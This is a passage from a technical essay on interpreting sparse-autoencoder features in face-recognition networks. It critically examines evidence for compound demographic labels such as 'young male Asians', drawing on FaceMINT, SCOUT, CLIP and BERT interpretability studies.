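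The celebrity photographs were a narrower test of race, because 40 of the 50 celebrities were white, nine were African-American and one was biracial. Men and women lay in different parts of the map, and darker-skinned faces gathered in one corner, so a small patch will often contain people of one gender and similar skin colour. Pairs of celebrities that drew a response from the same cell were more alike in how feminine they looked than other pairs were.

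Someone who saw only the faces in such a patch might reasonably give it a compound label such as "young white women". The label could have high precision but low recall, since most faces of young white women might be elsewhere on the map.

Visual similarity does not account for all the cells either. Cao and colleagues asked some patients how closely they associated the celebrities with one another and how alike the celebrities looked. Among 62 cells that responded to several people, 16 followed visual similarity alone, six followed association alone, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither. These cells are in areas that use information from the visual system for memory, so they are a less direct comparison for a face template than the macaque face cells.

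### Clean directions behind mixed units

Supporters of labels can accept almost everything that Parde and colleagues found and still disagree about what follows from it. A mixed unit may be a poor choice of direction in a space that has good ones. Suppose a template had only two numbers, and that the network represented gender as g (1 for men, −1 for women) and age as a (1 for young, −1 for old). If the units lay at 45 degrees to these directions, their activations would be

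u₁ = (g + a)/√2 and u₂ = (g − a)/√2.

| Face | Gender g | Age a | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young man | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Old man | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Young woman | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Old woman | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0 |

Each unit mixes gender and age, but the sum of the two units divided by √2 gives the gender value g exactly. Unit 1 adds the two attributes, and its strongest examples are all young men, even though the network represents gender and age independently.

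Parde and colleagues object only to reading the units one by one. Their analysis found a direction that predicts gender well, and they describe the principal components as a "special", interpretable rotation of the units. But principal components are a limited way to search for features. There can be at most 512 of them, they must all be at right angles to one another, and they are chosen by how much the templates vary along them, whether or not that variation matches an attribute. The gender direction was spread over about 50 of them. A sparse autoencoder has none of these restrictions, so one of its features could fit a label that no unit or component fits.

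### Other layers and other networks

The second reply is that findings from the final layer of one network may not hold for other layers or other networks. Parde and colleagues repeated their analysis on a face-recognition network with a different architecture and got the same results for its units and its components, so the findings are probably not specific to one network. But both analyses concern output units, where the argument from rotation is strongest.

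The argument is weaker for hidden layers. A network usually applies a ReLU to each hidden unit separately, so rotating the activations before that step would change what the next layer receives. The individual axes therefore affect the network's calculations, and training can favor some over others. This fits Diniz and Schwartz's finding that single hidden units could predict gender very well, and that small groups of units did worse in the last layers. It may also explain why DeepID2+ had such good single-attribute units near its output, since those units switch on and off as units do after a ReLU. But the two networks also differed in training and design, so the ReLU may not be the whole explanation.

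Results from another network are harder to reconcile with the idea that all units do much the same job. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a subset of units was selective for particular people, and that these units also helped to distinguish new faces. Manipulating the network showed that the selective units were important for recognition. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, because a unit can help separate thousands of people without responding unusually strongly to any of them. But the paper also describes region coding, in which a unit responds to a bounded group of similar faces, similar to the coding in human cells. If such units are common, some mixtures are more than weighted sums of attributes, and a label would have to describe the group of faces.

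## The view that a feature encodes a named combination

Sometimes a short phrase, such as "bald white men", describes nearly all the faces that activate a feature. The simplest hypothesis is then that the feature encodes that combination and that all three words belong in its label. For face recognition, the evidence for this view comes from sparse features rather than from the units of a template.

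In *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rot and Grm (2024) borrowed the approach from research on language models. They turned face templates into sparse features, looked for the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, and generated artificial pictures as a second check. A gated sparse autoencoder uses one part of its encoder to choose which features are active and another to set how active they are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the choice, so it shrinks the activations less. Rot and Grm also co-wrote FaceMINT and SCOUT, so the main evidence from face templates comes from one research group.

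### From half a million features to sixteen labels

For FaceMINT, Rot and colleagues studied two networks. AdaFace is a convolutional network. SwinFace is a transformer, and its developers trained it to estimate age, expression and other attributes as well as to recognise faces. For each network, Rot and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (basic, gated, TopK and JumpReLU) on templates from Glint360K. The eight autoencoders have more than 500,000 features between them, far too many to inspect, so Rot and colleagues sampled them:

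1. They considered features that were active on between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of the photographs, or roughly 170 to 17,000 of the 17 million.
2. They took 200 features from each autoencoder and rejected any that responded to only one person.
3. For each remaining feature, two examiners separately looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly, and tried to find a pattern that most of them shared.
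4. They counted the feature as interpretable only if both examiners agreed on the interpretation.
5. They generated a picture that activated the feature strongly and checked whether it fitted the interpretation.

They chose this range because features below it usually had too few photographs to reveal a pattern. Most of the features they investigated that were active on more than 10 per cent of the photographs had no visible pattern, even among the strongest examples.

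To generate a picture, the software searches for the image I that maximises

a(I) − R(I),

where a(I) is the feature's activation and R(I) is a penalty that discourages unnatural images. The picture is the output of a second, untrained network with random weights, and the software adjusts those weights instead of the pixels. This technique, called a deep image prior, works because the structure of such a network already favours coherent shapes over noise.

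A generated picture doesn't come from the photograph collection, so it helps check for accidents of that collection. If a feature responded only to Asian faces, nothing in the search would specifically push the picture towards a young man. But the check can't distinguish a conjunction from an additive mixture, because a young Asian man gives the highest activation either way. The search also failed to produce a coherent picture for around 20 per cent of the AdaFace features that Rot and colleagues tried and around 75 per cent of the SwinFace features.

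Rot and colleagues published 16 labels. The table includes the results of a survey in which 89 people described the strongest photographs in their own words. The last column covers only the people who agreed with the label, and gives the share of them who also thought the generated picture showed the same thing. A dash means Rot and colleagues give no figure.

| Label | Network | Autoencoder | Agreed with label | Accepted generated picture |
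|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young male Asians | AdaFace | JumpReLU | 95.5% | 88.2% |
| Older men, beards | AdaFace | JumpReLU | 97.7% | 86.5% |
| Bald white men | AdaFace | TopK | 97.7% | 70.1% |
| Caricatures, comics | AdaFace | JumpReLU | 98.9% | 100% |
| Infants | AdaFace | JumpReLU | 97.7% | 100% |
| Bindi | AdaFace | JumpReLU | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| Overweight (both genders) | AdaFace | JumpReLU | 59.6% | – |
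| Baseball caps | AdaFace | JumpReLU | – | – |
| Mouth obstructed | SwinFace | Gated | 95.5% | – |
| Squinting | SwinFace | JumpReLU | 24.7% | 57.1% |
| Red cheeks | SwinFace | TopK | 19.1% | 66.6% |
| Large forehead | SwinFace | Gated | 16.9% | – |
| Eyeglasses | SwinFace | Gated | – | – |
| Dark hair, background | SwinFace | Gated | – | – |
| Arab headdress | SwinFace | Gated | – | – |
| Nasolabial folds | SwinFace | Gated | – | – |

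The three labels that combine demographic attributes all describe features in AdaFace. This helps the case for named combinations, because AdaFace's developers didn't train it on labels for age, gender or race. It also helps that the examiners didn't attach a gender to every feature. They noted that the "overweight" feature responded to both men and women, so they could recognise a feature that didn't depend on gender.

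However, Rot and colleagues say that "relatively few" features have a readily apparent interpretation, and they give no total. If the examiners inspected 200 features from each of the eight autoencoders, the 16 published labels cover 1 per cent of them. The 16 are only examples, so the share of features that could be interpreted may be higher. None of the 16 labels appears for both networks, so the list offers no evidence that a second network has a feature for young Asian men, although Rot and colleagues report that the two networks share many concepts.

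### Why the search favours narrow labels

The range of activation frequencies affects which labels could appear in the list. A feature that responded to every man, every white face or every young face would be active on millions of photographs, far above the limit of about 17,000. A feature can fall within the range if it responds to something rare, such as a bindi, or to a small part of a large group. Common attributes such as "male" and "white" could therefore enter the list only as parts of narrower labels. The absence of a plain "male" feature from the list is no evidence that AdaFace's autoencoders lack one.

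The limit also caps recall. Suppose young Asian men appeared in 1 per cent of Glint360K, or 170,000 photographs. A feature active on at most 17,000 photographs would miss at least 90 per cent of them. The label "young male Asians" could still have high precision, but something not included in the label would have to distinguish the faces that activate the feature from those of other young Asian men.

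Features in this range also account for only a small part of how the autoencoder represents a typical face, even if the combinations they are said to encode are real. Seven of the eight AdaFace labels come from the JumpReLU autoencoder. About 43,600 of its features were active at least once during training, and an average of 941 are active in a template. Features in the inspected range are each active on at most one photograph in a thousand, so even if all 43,600 were in that range, an average template would have no more than 44 active features. At least 95 per cent of the active features in an average template therefore lie outside the range.

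### What the survey measured

Rot and colleagues recruited the 89 participants through their research groups and social media. Nine said they were experts in biometrics. The participants looked at the photographs that activated a feature most strongly and wrote down what the photographs had in common. Rot and colleagues counted an answer as agreement if it mentioned a similar concept.

This rule makes compound labels easy to agree with. Rot and colleagues list "East Asian phenotype" among the answers that agreed with "young male Asians", although it leaves out age and gender. "Asian guys" also counted. For "bald white men", three of the five sample answers mention only baldness. A label with three parts gives people three ways to agree with it, so the 97.7 per cent agreement with "bald white men" doesn't mean that 97.7 per cent of people noticed all three traits. But people often leave out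 what they take for granted, and someone who wrote "bald" may well have noticed that all the faces were white and male. A better survey would have asked about each word separately.

The rule can't explain all of the high scores, because the simple labels "infants" and "caricatures, comics" did just as well, so people can agree easily when a pattern is obvious. Both examiners had accepted "large forehead", but only about 15 of the 89 participants agreed, even though Rot and colleagues also counted "elliptical head shape" as a match. Other participants mentioned pointy noses or direct eye contact. Two examiners can evidently agree on a pattern that most people don't see, although the three compound labels don't have this problem.

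Participants could see the same pattern without knowing what activates the feature, because they saw only photographs near the top of the ranking, with no young Asian women or elderly Asian men for comparison. The question about generated pictures has a similar weakness. Participants were asked whether the picture matched the concept they had named, so someone who wrote "East Asian phenotype" and accepted the picture confirmed only one word of the label. Rot and colleagues then compared the strongest and weakest examples and edited faces, which are more direct ways to test a label.

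### Starting from a phrase

Todorov and colleagues reverse the search. Their method, SCOUT, starts with a phrase such as "bald person" and looks for a sparse feature that fits it. It doesn't use the two examiners, and it can search every feature in the dictionary.

They tested four face-recognition networks, which differ in design, training method and training data:

| Network | Design | Training method | Training photographs |
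|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | Convolutional | AdaFace | MS1MV2 |
| ARC-iR100 | Convolutional | ArcFace | WebFace42M |
| ADA-ViT | Transformer | AdaFace | WebFace4M |
| SWIN-T | Transformer | CosFace, another margin method | MS1MV2 |

For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, of which an average template activates 32. The average feature is therefore active on about 0.4 per cent of the photographs (some 66,000), making it considerably broader than the features Rot and colleagues inspected. The smaller dictionary also rebuilds the templates less accurately, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of only 0.77 to 0.83, compared with almost 1 for FaceMINT's TopK autoencoders. At a similarity of 0.8, 36 per cent of the template's squared length lies at right angles to the rebuilt version, so the 8,192 features leave out a good deal of what the template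 contains.

To search for a concept c, Todorov and colleagues give CLIP three phrases that describe it and three that describe its absence. For baldness, the positive phrases are "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", and the negative ones are about thick hair, voluminous hair and hair partings. CLIP gives every photograph I in Glint360K a confidence score s(I). The 1,024 photographs with the highest scores form the positive set P, and the 1,024 with the lowest form the negative set N. The selectivity of feature n is

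Sₙ(c) = (share of P with zₙ(I) > τ) − (share of N with zₙ(I) > τ),

where zₙ(I) is the feature's activation and τ is the threshold above which it counts as active. A feature that is active on 90 per cent of the positive photographs and 5 per cent of the negative ones scores 0.85. A feature that is active on everything scores zero.

For each of the ten most selective features, they then compute concept agreement over the 10,000 photographs that activate it most strongly, using no person more than once:

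Aₙ(c) = (number of these photographs with s(I) > ½) / 10,000.

A feature is kept if at least 80 per cent of its 10,000 top-ranked photographs fit the concept. This is a much tougher test than looking at 256 photographs, because the label has to hold far down the ranking and across thousands of people. Up to 2,000 photographs can still fall outside the concept.

The weakness for compound labels is the negative set. The photographs with the lowest scores probably differ from the concept in as many ways as possible, so few of them will be near misses. In a search for "young East Asian man", a feature that is active on every East Asian face, whatever its age or gender, would get a perfect selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1 if the negative set contained no East Asian faces. If the negative set instead consisted of young East Asian women and elderly East Asian men, the feature would be active on all of them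 too, and its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0.

Concept agreement may catch this mistake. If only 45 per cent of the feature's top photographs show young men, and CLIP scores the others below ½, the feature fails the 80 per cent test. But it would pass if 85 per cent of the East Asian faces near the top of the ranking happened to belong to young men. It could also pass if the negative phrases described elderly European women, because a young East Asian woman might well be closer to the positive phrases and score above ½. A compound label could therefore pass the test even if the feature encodes just one part of it.

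### Changing a template along one feature

Todorov and colleagues also tested whether a feature could be used to change a face. They scale the feature's decoder direction to length 1, call it d, and add some of it to a template x that also has length 1:

x′(α) = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖.

The number α sets the strength of the change, and the division restores the template to length 1. A separate network then turns the new template into a picture, so that people and CLIP can identify what has changed.

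They report two measurements. The gain is CLIP's score for the concept in the changed picture minus its score in a picture made from the original template. The similarity is the cosine between x′(α) and x, and it depends mostly on geometry. If d is at right angles to x, the similarity is

1 / √(1 + α²),

which is 0.98 at α = 0.2, 0.93 at α = 0.4 and 0.71 at α = 1, whatever the feature encodes. High similarity at a small α is therefore unsurprising. What matters is how much gain a change of that size produces.

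For baldness, Todorov and colleagues changed 100 templates from LFW. At α = 0.4, the average gain was between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the network. They also used two different image generators to produce pictures for four other concepts. Each concept became stronger with both generators, though by different amounts, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of one generator.

They then compared SCOUT with two tools that edit the picture, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, using 100 photographs per concept from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. Each cell below gives the maximum gain, followed by the similarity at that gain.

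| Concept | One sparse feature (SCOUT) | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

The maximum is the highest gain that at least a tenth of the combinations of photograph and network reached, so it is not a typical gain, and the similarity is averaged over only the combinations that reached it. SCOUT also has an advantage on similarity because it compares the two templates directly, while the other tools compute a new template from an edited picture in which other things may have changed. Still, a single feature can clearly add baldness or glasses to the pictures that the picture-making network produces.

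If the feature's direction is at right angles to the template, the similarity of 0.76 for "East Asian" corresponds to an α of about 0.86, and the 0.91 for baldness corresponds to about 0.46. The template therefore had to move almost twice as far for "East Asian", for a little over half the gain. Several features may share the information about apparent race, so that moving along one of them changes only part of it. Or apparent race may be more closely tied to identity than baldness is, so that any convincing change moves the template a long way. StyleCLIP's similarity of 0.12 fits the second explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out the first.

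The gain measures only the concept that Todorov and colleagues searched for. If the direction for "bald" also made faces look older and more masculine, the gain for baldness would be just as high. The correct label might then be "bald older men". Measuring the gain for age, gender and race along the same direction would reveal this, but the gain for baldness and the similarity would not. All four concepts in the comparison are single attributes, so the results show that one feature can control one named attribute. That supports the single-attribute view at least as much as the view that features encode named combinations.

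The method is also somewhat circular, because CLIP is used both to select the feature and to evaluate it. Todorov and colleagues reduce the problem by using different phrases for selection and evaluation. The evaluation has five positive and five negative phrases, and they average over all 100 ways to choose three of each. This guards against a feature that fits only one wording, but not against a mistake that CLIP makes with every wording. If CLIP tended to give older faces a high score for baldness, it could select an age feature as the baldness feature and then give it a high score in the evaluation.

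Todorov and colleagues also checked whether such changes would disrupt recognition. They moved one template of each LFW pair along every feature in turn, with α = 1, and used a threshold at which 1 per cent of the original pairs of different people matched. The four networks failed to match 0.20 to 0.33 per cent of genuine pairs before the change, and 0.63 to 0.73 per cent with the most disruptive feature. These results are weak evidence that no single feature matters much for identity, because a genuine pair can lose much of its similarity and still match at this threshold. For example, if the feature's direction is at right angles to both templates of a genuine pair, a similarity of 0.5 falls to about 0.35, which is still above AdaFace's threshold of 0.25.

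### Age, gender and race inside CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the last convolutional layer of several versions of CLIP and inspected a sample of 50 units. They could interpret 76 per cent of the sample, and another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things. The interpretable share is far higher than Rot and colleagues found among sparse features of face templates, but CLIP learned from captioned pictures, which may encourage units that match words.

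Some units in OpenAI's CLIP respond to age, to facial features such as moustaches, or to gender, including concepts that people associate with a gender. Goh and colleagues found that race usually appears instead through units for regions of the world, which respond to the faces of a region's most common ethnicity and also to its place names, clothing, buildings and wildlife. They also reported a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism and an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America. These units combine attributes, but the combinations follow what people write about pictures and would be hard to guess from a list of facial traits.

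Labelling a feature from its strongest examples can be misleading, as one of the region units shows. Goh and colleagues collected images that activated an East Africa unit to different degrees, and labelled them without knowing the activations. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. The medium activations, which are much more common, were mostly about ethnicity. Someone who saw only the top images would have called it a unit for national symbols and missed its most frequent use. The kind of image that activates the "young male Asians" feature could change in a similar way further down its ranking, beyond the 256 photographs that the examiners saw.

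Later work found more mixing in CLIP's units. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces how each unit affects the output through later parts of the network, instead of looking at which images activate it. By this method, each unit corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) divided each unit's effect among the attention heads that read from it, which combine information from different places in the image. Some unit-head pairs represented narrower concepts than the whole unit did. So a unit with a compound label may pass on different parts of the combination through different attention heads.

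### "And" or "or"

A feature can also combine two things without requiring both. Goh and colleagues mention a unit in an older image network, InceptionV1, that responds to cats' heads and to cars. The pictures they generated to activate it showed complete cats' heads with whiskers as well as the metal and corners of cars. They concluded that the unit responds to a cat *or* a car, rather than to something the two share, which they had considered because a cat's eyes look a little like headlights. The label "cat, car" would be correct, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean a cat in a car.

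The mistake is obvious with cats and cars but harder to see with facial attributes, because they often occur together. For example, old age and a beard might each add 0.5 to the input of a feature labeled "older men, beards". The encoder then subtracts an offset from that input before applying the ReLU. The activations below are invented.

| Face | Input | Activation with offset 0.75 | Activation with offset 0.25 |
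|---|---|---|---|
| Old man with a beard | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Old man without a beard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Young man with a beard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Young man without a beard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the larger offset, the feature activates only when a face shows both old age and a beard. With the smaller offset, either is enough, though faces with both still activate it most strongly. In both cases, the 256 photographs that activate the feature most strongly would show old men with beards, as long as the collection contained enough of them.

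## What the strongest and weakest examples show about a compound label

Rot and colleagues checked their labels by using classifiers to compare the 256 photographs that activate each feature most strongly with the 256 that activate it least. For the label "young male Asians", they used DeepFace for race and gender and FairFace for age.

| Classified as | 256 strongest | 256 weakest |
|---|---|---|
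| Asian | 250 | 48 |
| Male | 244 | 145 |
| Under 30 | 256 | 151 |

The paper's text gives the first figure as "250 of 265", but the counts in its histogram add up to 256. "Young" mostly means people in their twenties. FairFace put 196 of the strongest photographs in that age band, 57 in the 10–19 band and three in the 3–9 band.

These are separate counts, and the label needs the number of photographs that fit all three words at once. The separate counts put limits on it. Of the strongest photographs, six are not Asian according to DeepFace, 12 are not male, and none shows anyone of 30 or over. At most 18 photographs can therefore fail on any word, and the rest fit the whole label:

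250 + 244 + 256 − 2 × 256 = 238.

At most 244 of the strongest photographs can show young Asian men, because only 244 show men. So between 93 and 95 per cent of the strongest photographs fit the full label, if the classifiers are right. For the weakest photographs, the same sum gives a negative minimum, so the number of young Asian men could be anything from 0 to 48.

The counts are evidence against the simplest alternative, that the feature responds to Asian faces and ignores age and gender. In the weakest set, 57 per cent of the faces are male and 59 per cent are under 30. If that is roughly true of the Asian faces in the collection, and if age and gender are unrelated, about a third of those faces belong to young men. A feature that ignored age and gender should then have young men in about a third of its strongest photographs, but they appear in more than nine out of ten. Age and gender,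 or something correlated with them, must affect the ranking. But an additive mixture would have the same effect, so the counts don't show that the feature requires all three attributes.

The label "bald white men" does worse. DeepFace classified only 172 of the 256 strongest photographs as White, so if DeepFace is right, at most about two-thirds can fit the label. Rot and colleagues judged that almost all of the same photographs fit. Either DeepFace often misclassifies these men, or "white" is too narrow a word for them.

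### Fifty people in 256 photographs

The 256 strongest photographs for "young male Asians" show only 50 people, and 47 of the photographs show the same person. Photographs of one person nearly always agree on race and gender, and often on age, so they are not 47 separate pieces of evidence. A standard correction for this kind of repetition is

n_eff = n² / Σᵢ mᵢ²,

where n is the number of photographs and mᵢ is the number that show person i. The result is the number of different people, with one photograph each, who would give an equally precise estimate. Rot and colleagues report the number of people and the largest mᵢ, which is enough for an upper limit. The sum is smallest when the other photographs are spread evenly over the other people, which for "young male Asians" gives

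256² / (47² + 209² / 49) ≈ 21.

The last column of the table gives this limit for six of the labels.

| Label | People | Most photographs of one person | Equivalent number of people, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hair, background | 71 | 106 | 6 |
| Bindi | 41 | 92 | 7 |
| Older men, beards | 65 | 77 | 10 |
| Young male Asians | 50 | 47 | 21 |
| Infants | 122 | 8 | 113 |
| Bald white men | 246 | 3 | 236 |

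Twenty-one people are enough to make it very unlikely that the feature ignores age and gender, but they are weak evidence that it responds to young Asian men in general. Although at least 238 photographs fit the label, the 18 that may not fit could show 18 different people. In that case, only 32 of the 50 people would fit the label in every photograph. The true number is probably higher, but we can't confirm that from the published counts.

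On average, the strongest photographs for a feature show 144 different people and the weakest show 196. Rot and colleagues conclude that their features are only marginally more focused on identity than a random sample would be. But the autoencoders differ greatly. For the seven features from AdaFace's JumpReLU autoencoder, which include "young male Asians" and "older men, beards", the strongest photographs show an average of 86 people, compared with 189 for the other nine features.

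The examiners rejected features that responded to a single person, but that rule would not catch a feature that responds to one man and to people who look like him. If the man were young and Asian, "young male Asians" would accurately describe the photographs that activate the feature most strongly. Such a feature could have been in the examiners' sample, which came from features active on 170 to 17,000 photographs. Glint360K contains about 360,000 people, with an average of 47 photographs each, so a feature active on every photograph of 50 similar-looking people would be active on about 2,400 photographs.

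The strongest photographs don't seem to share an accidental property. Rot and colleagues estimated how far each head was turned to the left or right and found no significant difference between the strongest and weakest sets for any feature. They also saw no pattern in the lighting or background.

### What counts as a weakest example

A template unit can take negative values, so the bottom of its ranking is as informative as the top. A sparse feature has no such bottom end, because its activation is zero for every face whose encoder sum, the corresponding entry of Wx + b, falls short of the threshold. Features in the inspected range are active on at most 17,000 of 17 million photographs, which leaves more than 16.9 million tied for last place. Rot and colleagues don't explain how they chose 256 of them, and the choice matters:

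| How to choose the 256 weakest | What they would show |
|---|---|
| At random from the photographs at zero | Roughly the make-up of the whole collection |
| By the lowest encoder sum | The faces least like those that activate the feature |
| By the lowest activation above zero | The faces that only just activate the feature |

Even the second method might not find the opposite of the label. When Todorov and colleagues edit templates, they distinguish a step against a feature's direction from adding the opposite concept. For example, they don't assume that the reverse of a "bald" feature means thick hair.

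Two of Rot and colleagues' results don't fit their description of the weakest photographs as representative of a random sample. The first is that the weakest sets of 256 photographs show between 163 and 216 people, and one set includes 25 photographs of the same person. If everyone in Glint360K had the same number of photographs, a random set of 256 would contain an average of about 0.09 pairs that show the same person (32,640 possible pairs divided by 360,000 people). Even if some people have many more photographs than others, nearly all 256 should show different people.

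The weakest sets for the two labels also differ in racial makeup. DeepFace classified 18 of the 256 faces as Black in the set for "young male Asians" and 90 of 256 in the set for "bald white men". That gap is almost eight times its standard error. Two random samples from the same collection would practically never differ that much, so at least one of the sets is not a random sample.

We would expect a surplus of Black faces at the bottom of a ranking for "bald white men" by encoder sum. But such a ranking doesn't explain the weakest set for "young male Asians", which has more Asian faces than the weakest set for "bald white men" (48 against 32) and more people under 30 than the weakest sets for "infants" and "older men, beards" (151 against 116 and 123). A small surplus of young and Asian faces would make more sense if these were the faces that only just activate the feature. That would count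 against the label, because DeepFace classified 153 of the 256 faces as White.

The weakest photographs are also a poor test of a label when the concept is rare. The weakest set for "infants" contained no infants, and the one for "baseball caps" contained no caps. But if infants made up 0.5 per cent of the collection, more than a quarter of random samples of 256 photographs would also contain none. The weakest set for "older men, beards" contained older men without beards and younger men with beards, but no older men with beards. FairFace estimated that only ten of those 256 people were 60 or over, and some of the ten may have been women, so it isn't surprising that none had a beard.

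These older men without beards are near misses. If they were at zero, old age alone was not enough to activate the feature for them. To judge whether the beard matters, we also need to know whether older men with beards usually activate it. If most of them are at zero too, a beardless man at zero is no evidence about the importance of the beard.

### How many young Asian men the feature misses

The same counts allow a rough estimate of recall for "young male Asians". Rot and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it rests on weakest sets that are not clean samples, so only the order of magnitude matters. In the two weakest sets with race counts, 12.5 and 19 per cent of faces are Asian. Men make up 57 per cent of the one set with a gender count. The share of people under 30 runs from 45 to 59 per cent in the three sets with ages. If the attributes are unrelated, multiplying the lowest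 shares and then the highest gives

0.125 × 0.57 × 0.45 ≈ 3% and 0.19 × 0.57 × 0.59 ≈ 6%.

That is between 550,000 and 1.1 million photographs of young Asian men. A feature in the inspected range is active on at most 17,000 photographs. Even if all of them showed young Asian men, the feature's recall would be at most about 2 or 3 per cent.

The label could fully describe the feature only if the assumptions were badly wrong. For recall to reach 50 per cent, young Asian men could make up no more than 0.2 per cent of the collection. Among young Asian men, the feature may activate only for those who resemble a few particular people.

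Low recall also makes the weakest set hard to explain. If at least 97 per cent of young Asian men are at zero, they should be about as common among the photographs at zero as in the whole collection, and a random 256 should include 8 to 16 of them. Yet Rot and colleagues report that the Asian faces in the weakest set were "not young, not male", and that the people under 30 lacked the other attributes. Even with the lower estimate of 8, a random sample would contain no young Asian men only about once in 4,000 tries. Because some people appear in the set more than once, the chance is higher than that, but still low.

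Several things could explain the discrepancy. Young men might be much rarer among the Asian faces in Glint360K than among the others. But if young Asian men made up only 1 per cent of the collection, for example, and Asian faces were as common there as in this set, only about one Asian face in 19 would belong to a young man. The other figures suggest that the set may not be a random choice from the photographs at zero. Or the remark may describe an impression of the pictures rather than a count. The classifiers had already given a race, a gender and an age for each of the 256 photographs, so counting those labelled as young Asian men would show whether there were any. It would also help to know how often this feature is active, since the published range is wide.

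### Predicting a response from examples

One way to test whether extreme examples explain a feature is to ask people to use them. Rot and colleagues' survey only asked people to describe photographs and judge generated pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, set the harder task of predicting how the network would respond to a new image. They used InceptionV1, a network trained on everyday objects. They tested one feature map (the grid of responses that one filter gives across a picture) at a time and averaged it into a single value.

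In the main condition, participants saw nine images that activated the map strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were natural photographs and 82 per cent when they were generated pictures. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Generated pictures, which Rot and colleagues used as a second check on their labels, were therefore a poorer guide than natural photographs, at least for this network.

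A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of examples. People were right 73 per cent of the time when they saw one strongly activating photograph, and 91 per cent of the time when they saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. Some participants said the weak examples were important to their decisions. Experts on neural networks did no better than laypeople, so having few biometrics experts among the 89 survey participants is probably not a serious weakness.

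Borowski and colleagues also took the new photographs from the two extremes, because they wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. This makes the task too easy for testing a compound label. Suppose a participant had to choose between one of the strongest and one of the weakest photographs for "young male Asians". Someone who always picked the Asian face, and guessed when both or neither were Asian, would be right 89 per cent of the time on the classifiers' counts. Someone who used the whole label would be right about 96 per cent of the time, assuming none of the weakest photographs fits it. So a person could ignore two of the three words and still do almost as well as the participants in the experiment.

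Less extreme photographs would distinguish these strategies better. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues spent $12,000 on a much larger version of the task. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, then replaced the human participants with a program. It compares each new image with the nine strongest examples and picks the new image that is more similar to any one of them. The program made more mistakes when the new images had less extreme activations.

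The program is only a moderate substitute for people. It predicted human choices best in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71. Klindt and colleagues ran the harder versions of the task on one of those layers, which is very different from testing a compound label for a face. But a drop in accuracy away from the extremes would matter a great deal for the features in the inspected range, because if a feature is active on 17,000 photographs, the 256 strongest are only 1.5 per cent of them.

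### Patterns that change with the dataset

Strong examples can also share a clear pattern that has little to do with what a unit encodes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated units in the last layer of BERT, a language model. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question site, were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone using only one of these collections would have found a convincing label, but the label would have depended on the collection.

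Other units had the same problem. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

Both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of sentences from random directions, which are sums of all the units with arbitrary weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that those at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Where the collections of sentences lie in different parts of the space, each has its own group at the far end. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from about one pattern for every two sets to more than one per set.

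Face templates may well produce the same effect. Networks place faces of the same gender near one another, and probably faces of similar race and age too. The faces at the far end of a random direction could then share all three attributes, and an examiner would give the direction a compound label. With a high enough threshold, a random direction would also be active on only one photograph in a thousand, like a sparse feature. Giving the two examiners random directions in template space, mixed with the sparse features, would show how often random directions get labels such as "young male Asians". If such labels were as common for random directions as for sparse features, the strongest examples would be no evidence that the autoencoder had found anything special.

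Testing the label on a second collection of photographs would be another useful check, because Glint360K combines several large datasets and one of them could supply most of its photographs of young Asian men. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* tried to guard against a similar problem in language models.

 

That 2024 paper took its examples from at least two parts of the Pile, a mixture of many text collections, but left activations below the maximum range to future work. For faces, an analyst could use a separate collection with no young Asian men and rank its photographs by activation. A feature that required all three attributes (young, Asian and male) would stay at zero, while one that added them up might respond to older Asian men and would then get a different label.

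Some of BERT's directions kept their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each of four collections into five equal groups by activation and counted how often certain words appeared in each group. For 1.9 per cent of the combinations of unit and word, the frequency rose or fell steadily through all five groups in all four collections. By chance, this would happen about once in 13 million combinations. These trends were visible only because the groups covered the whole range of activations.

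### One photograph per person, from the whole range

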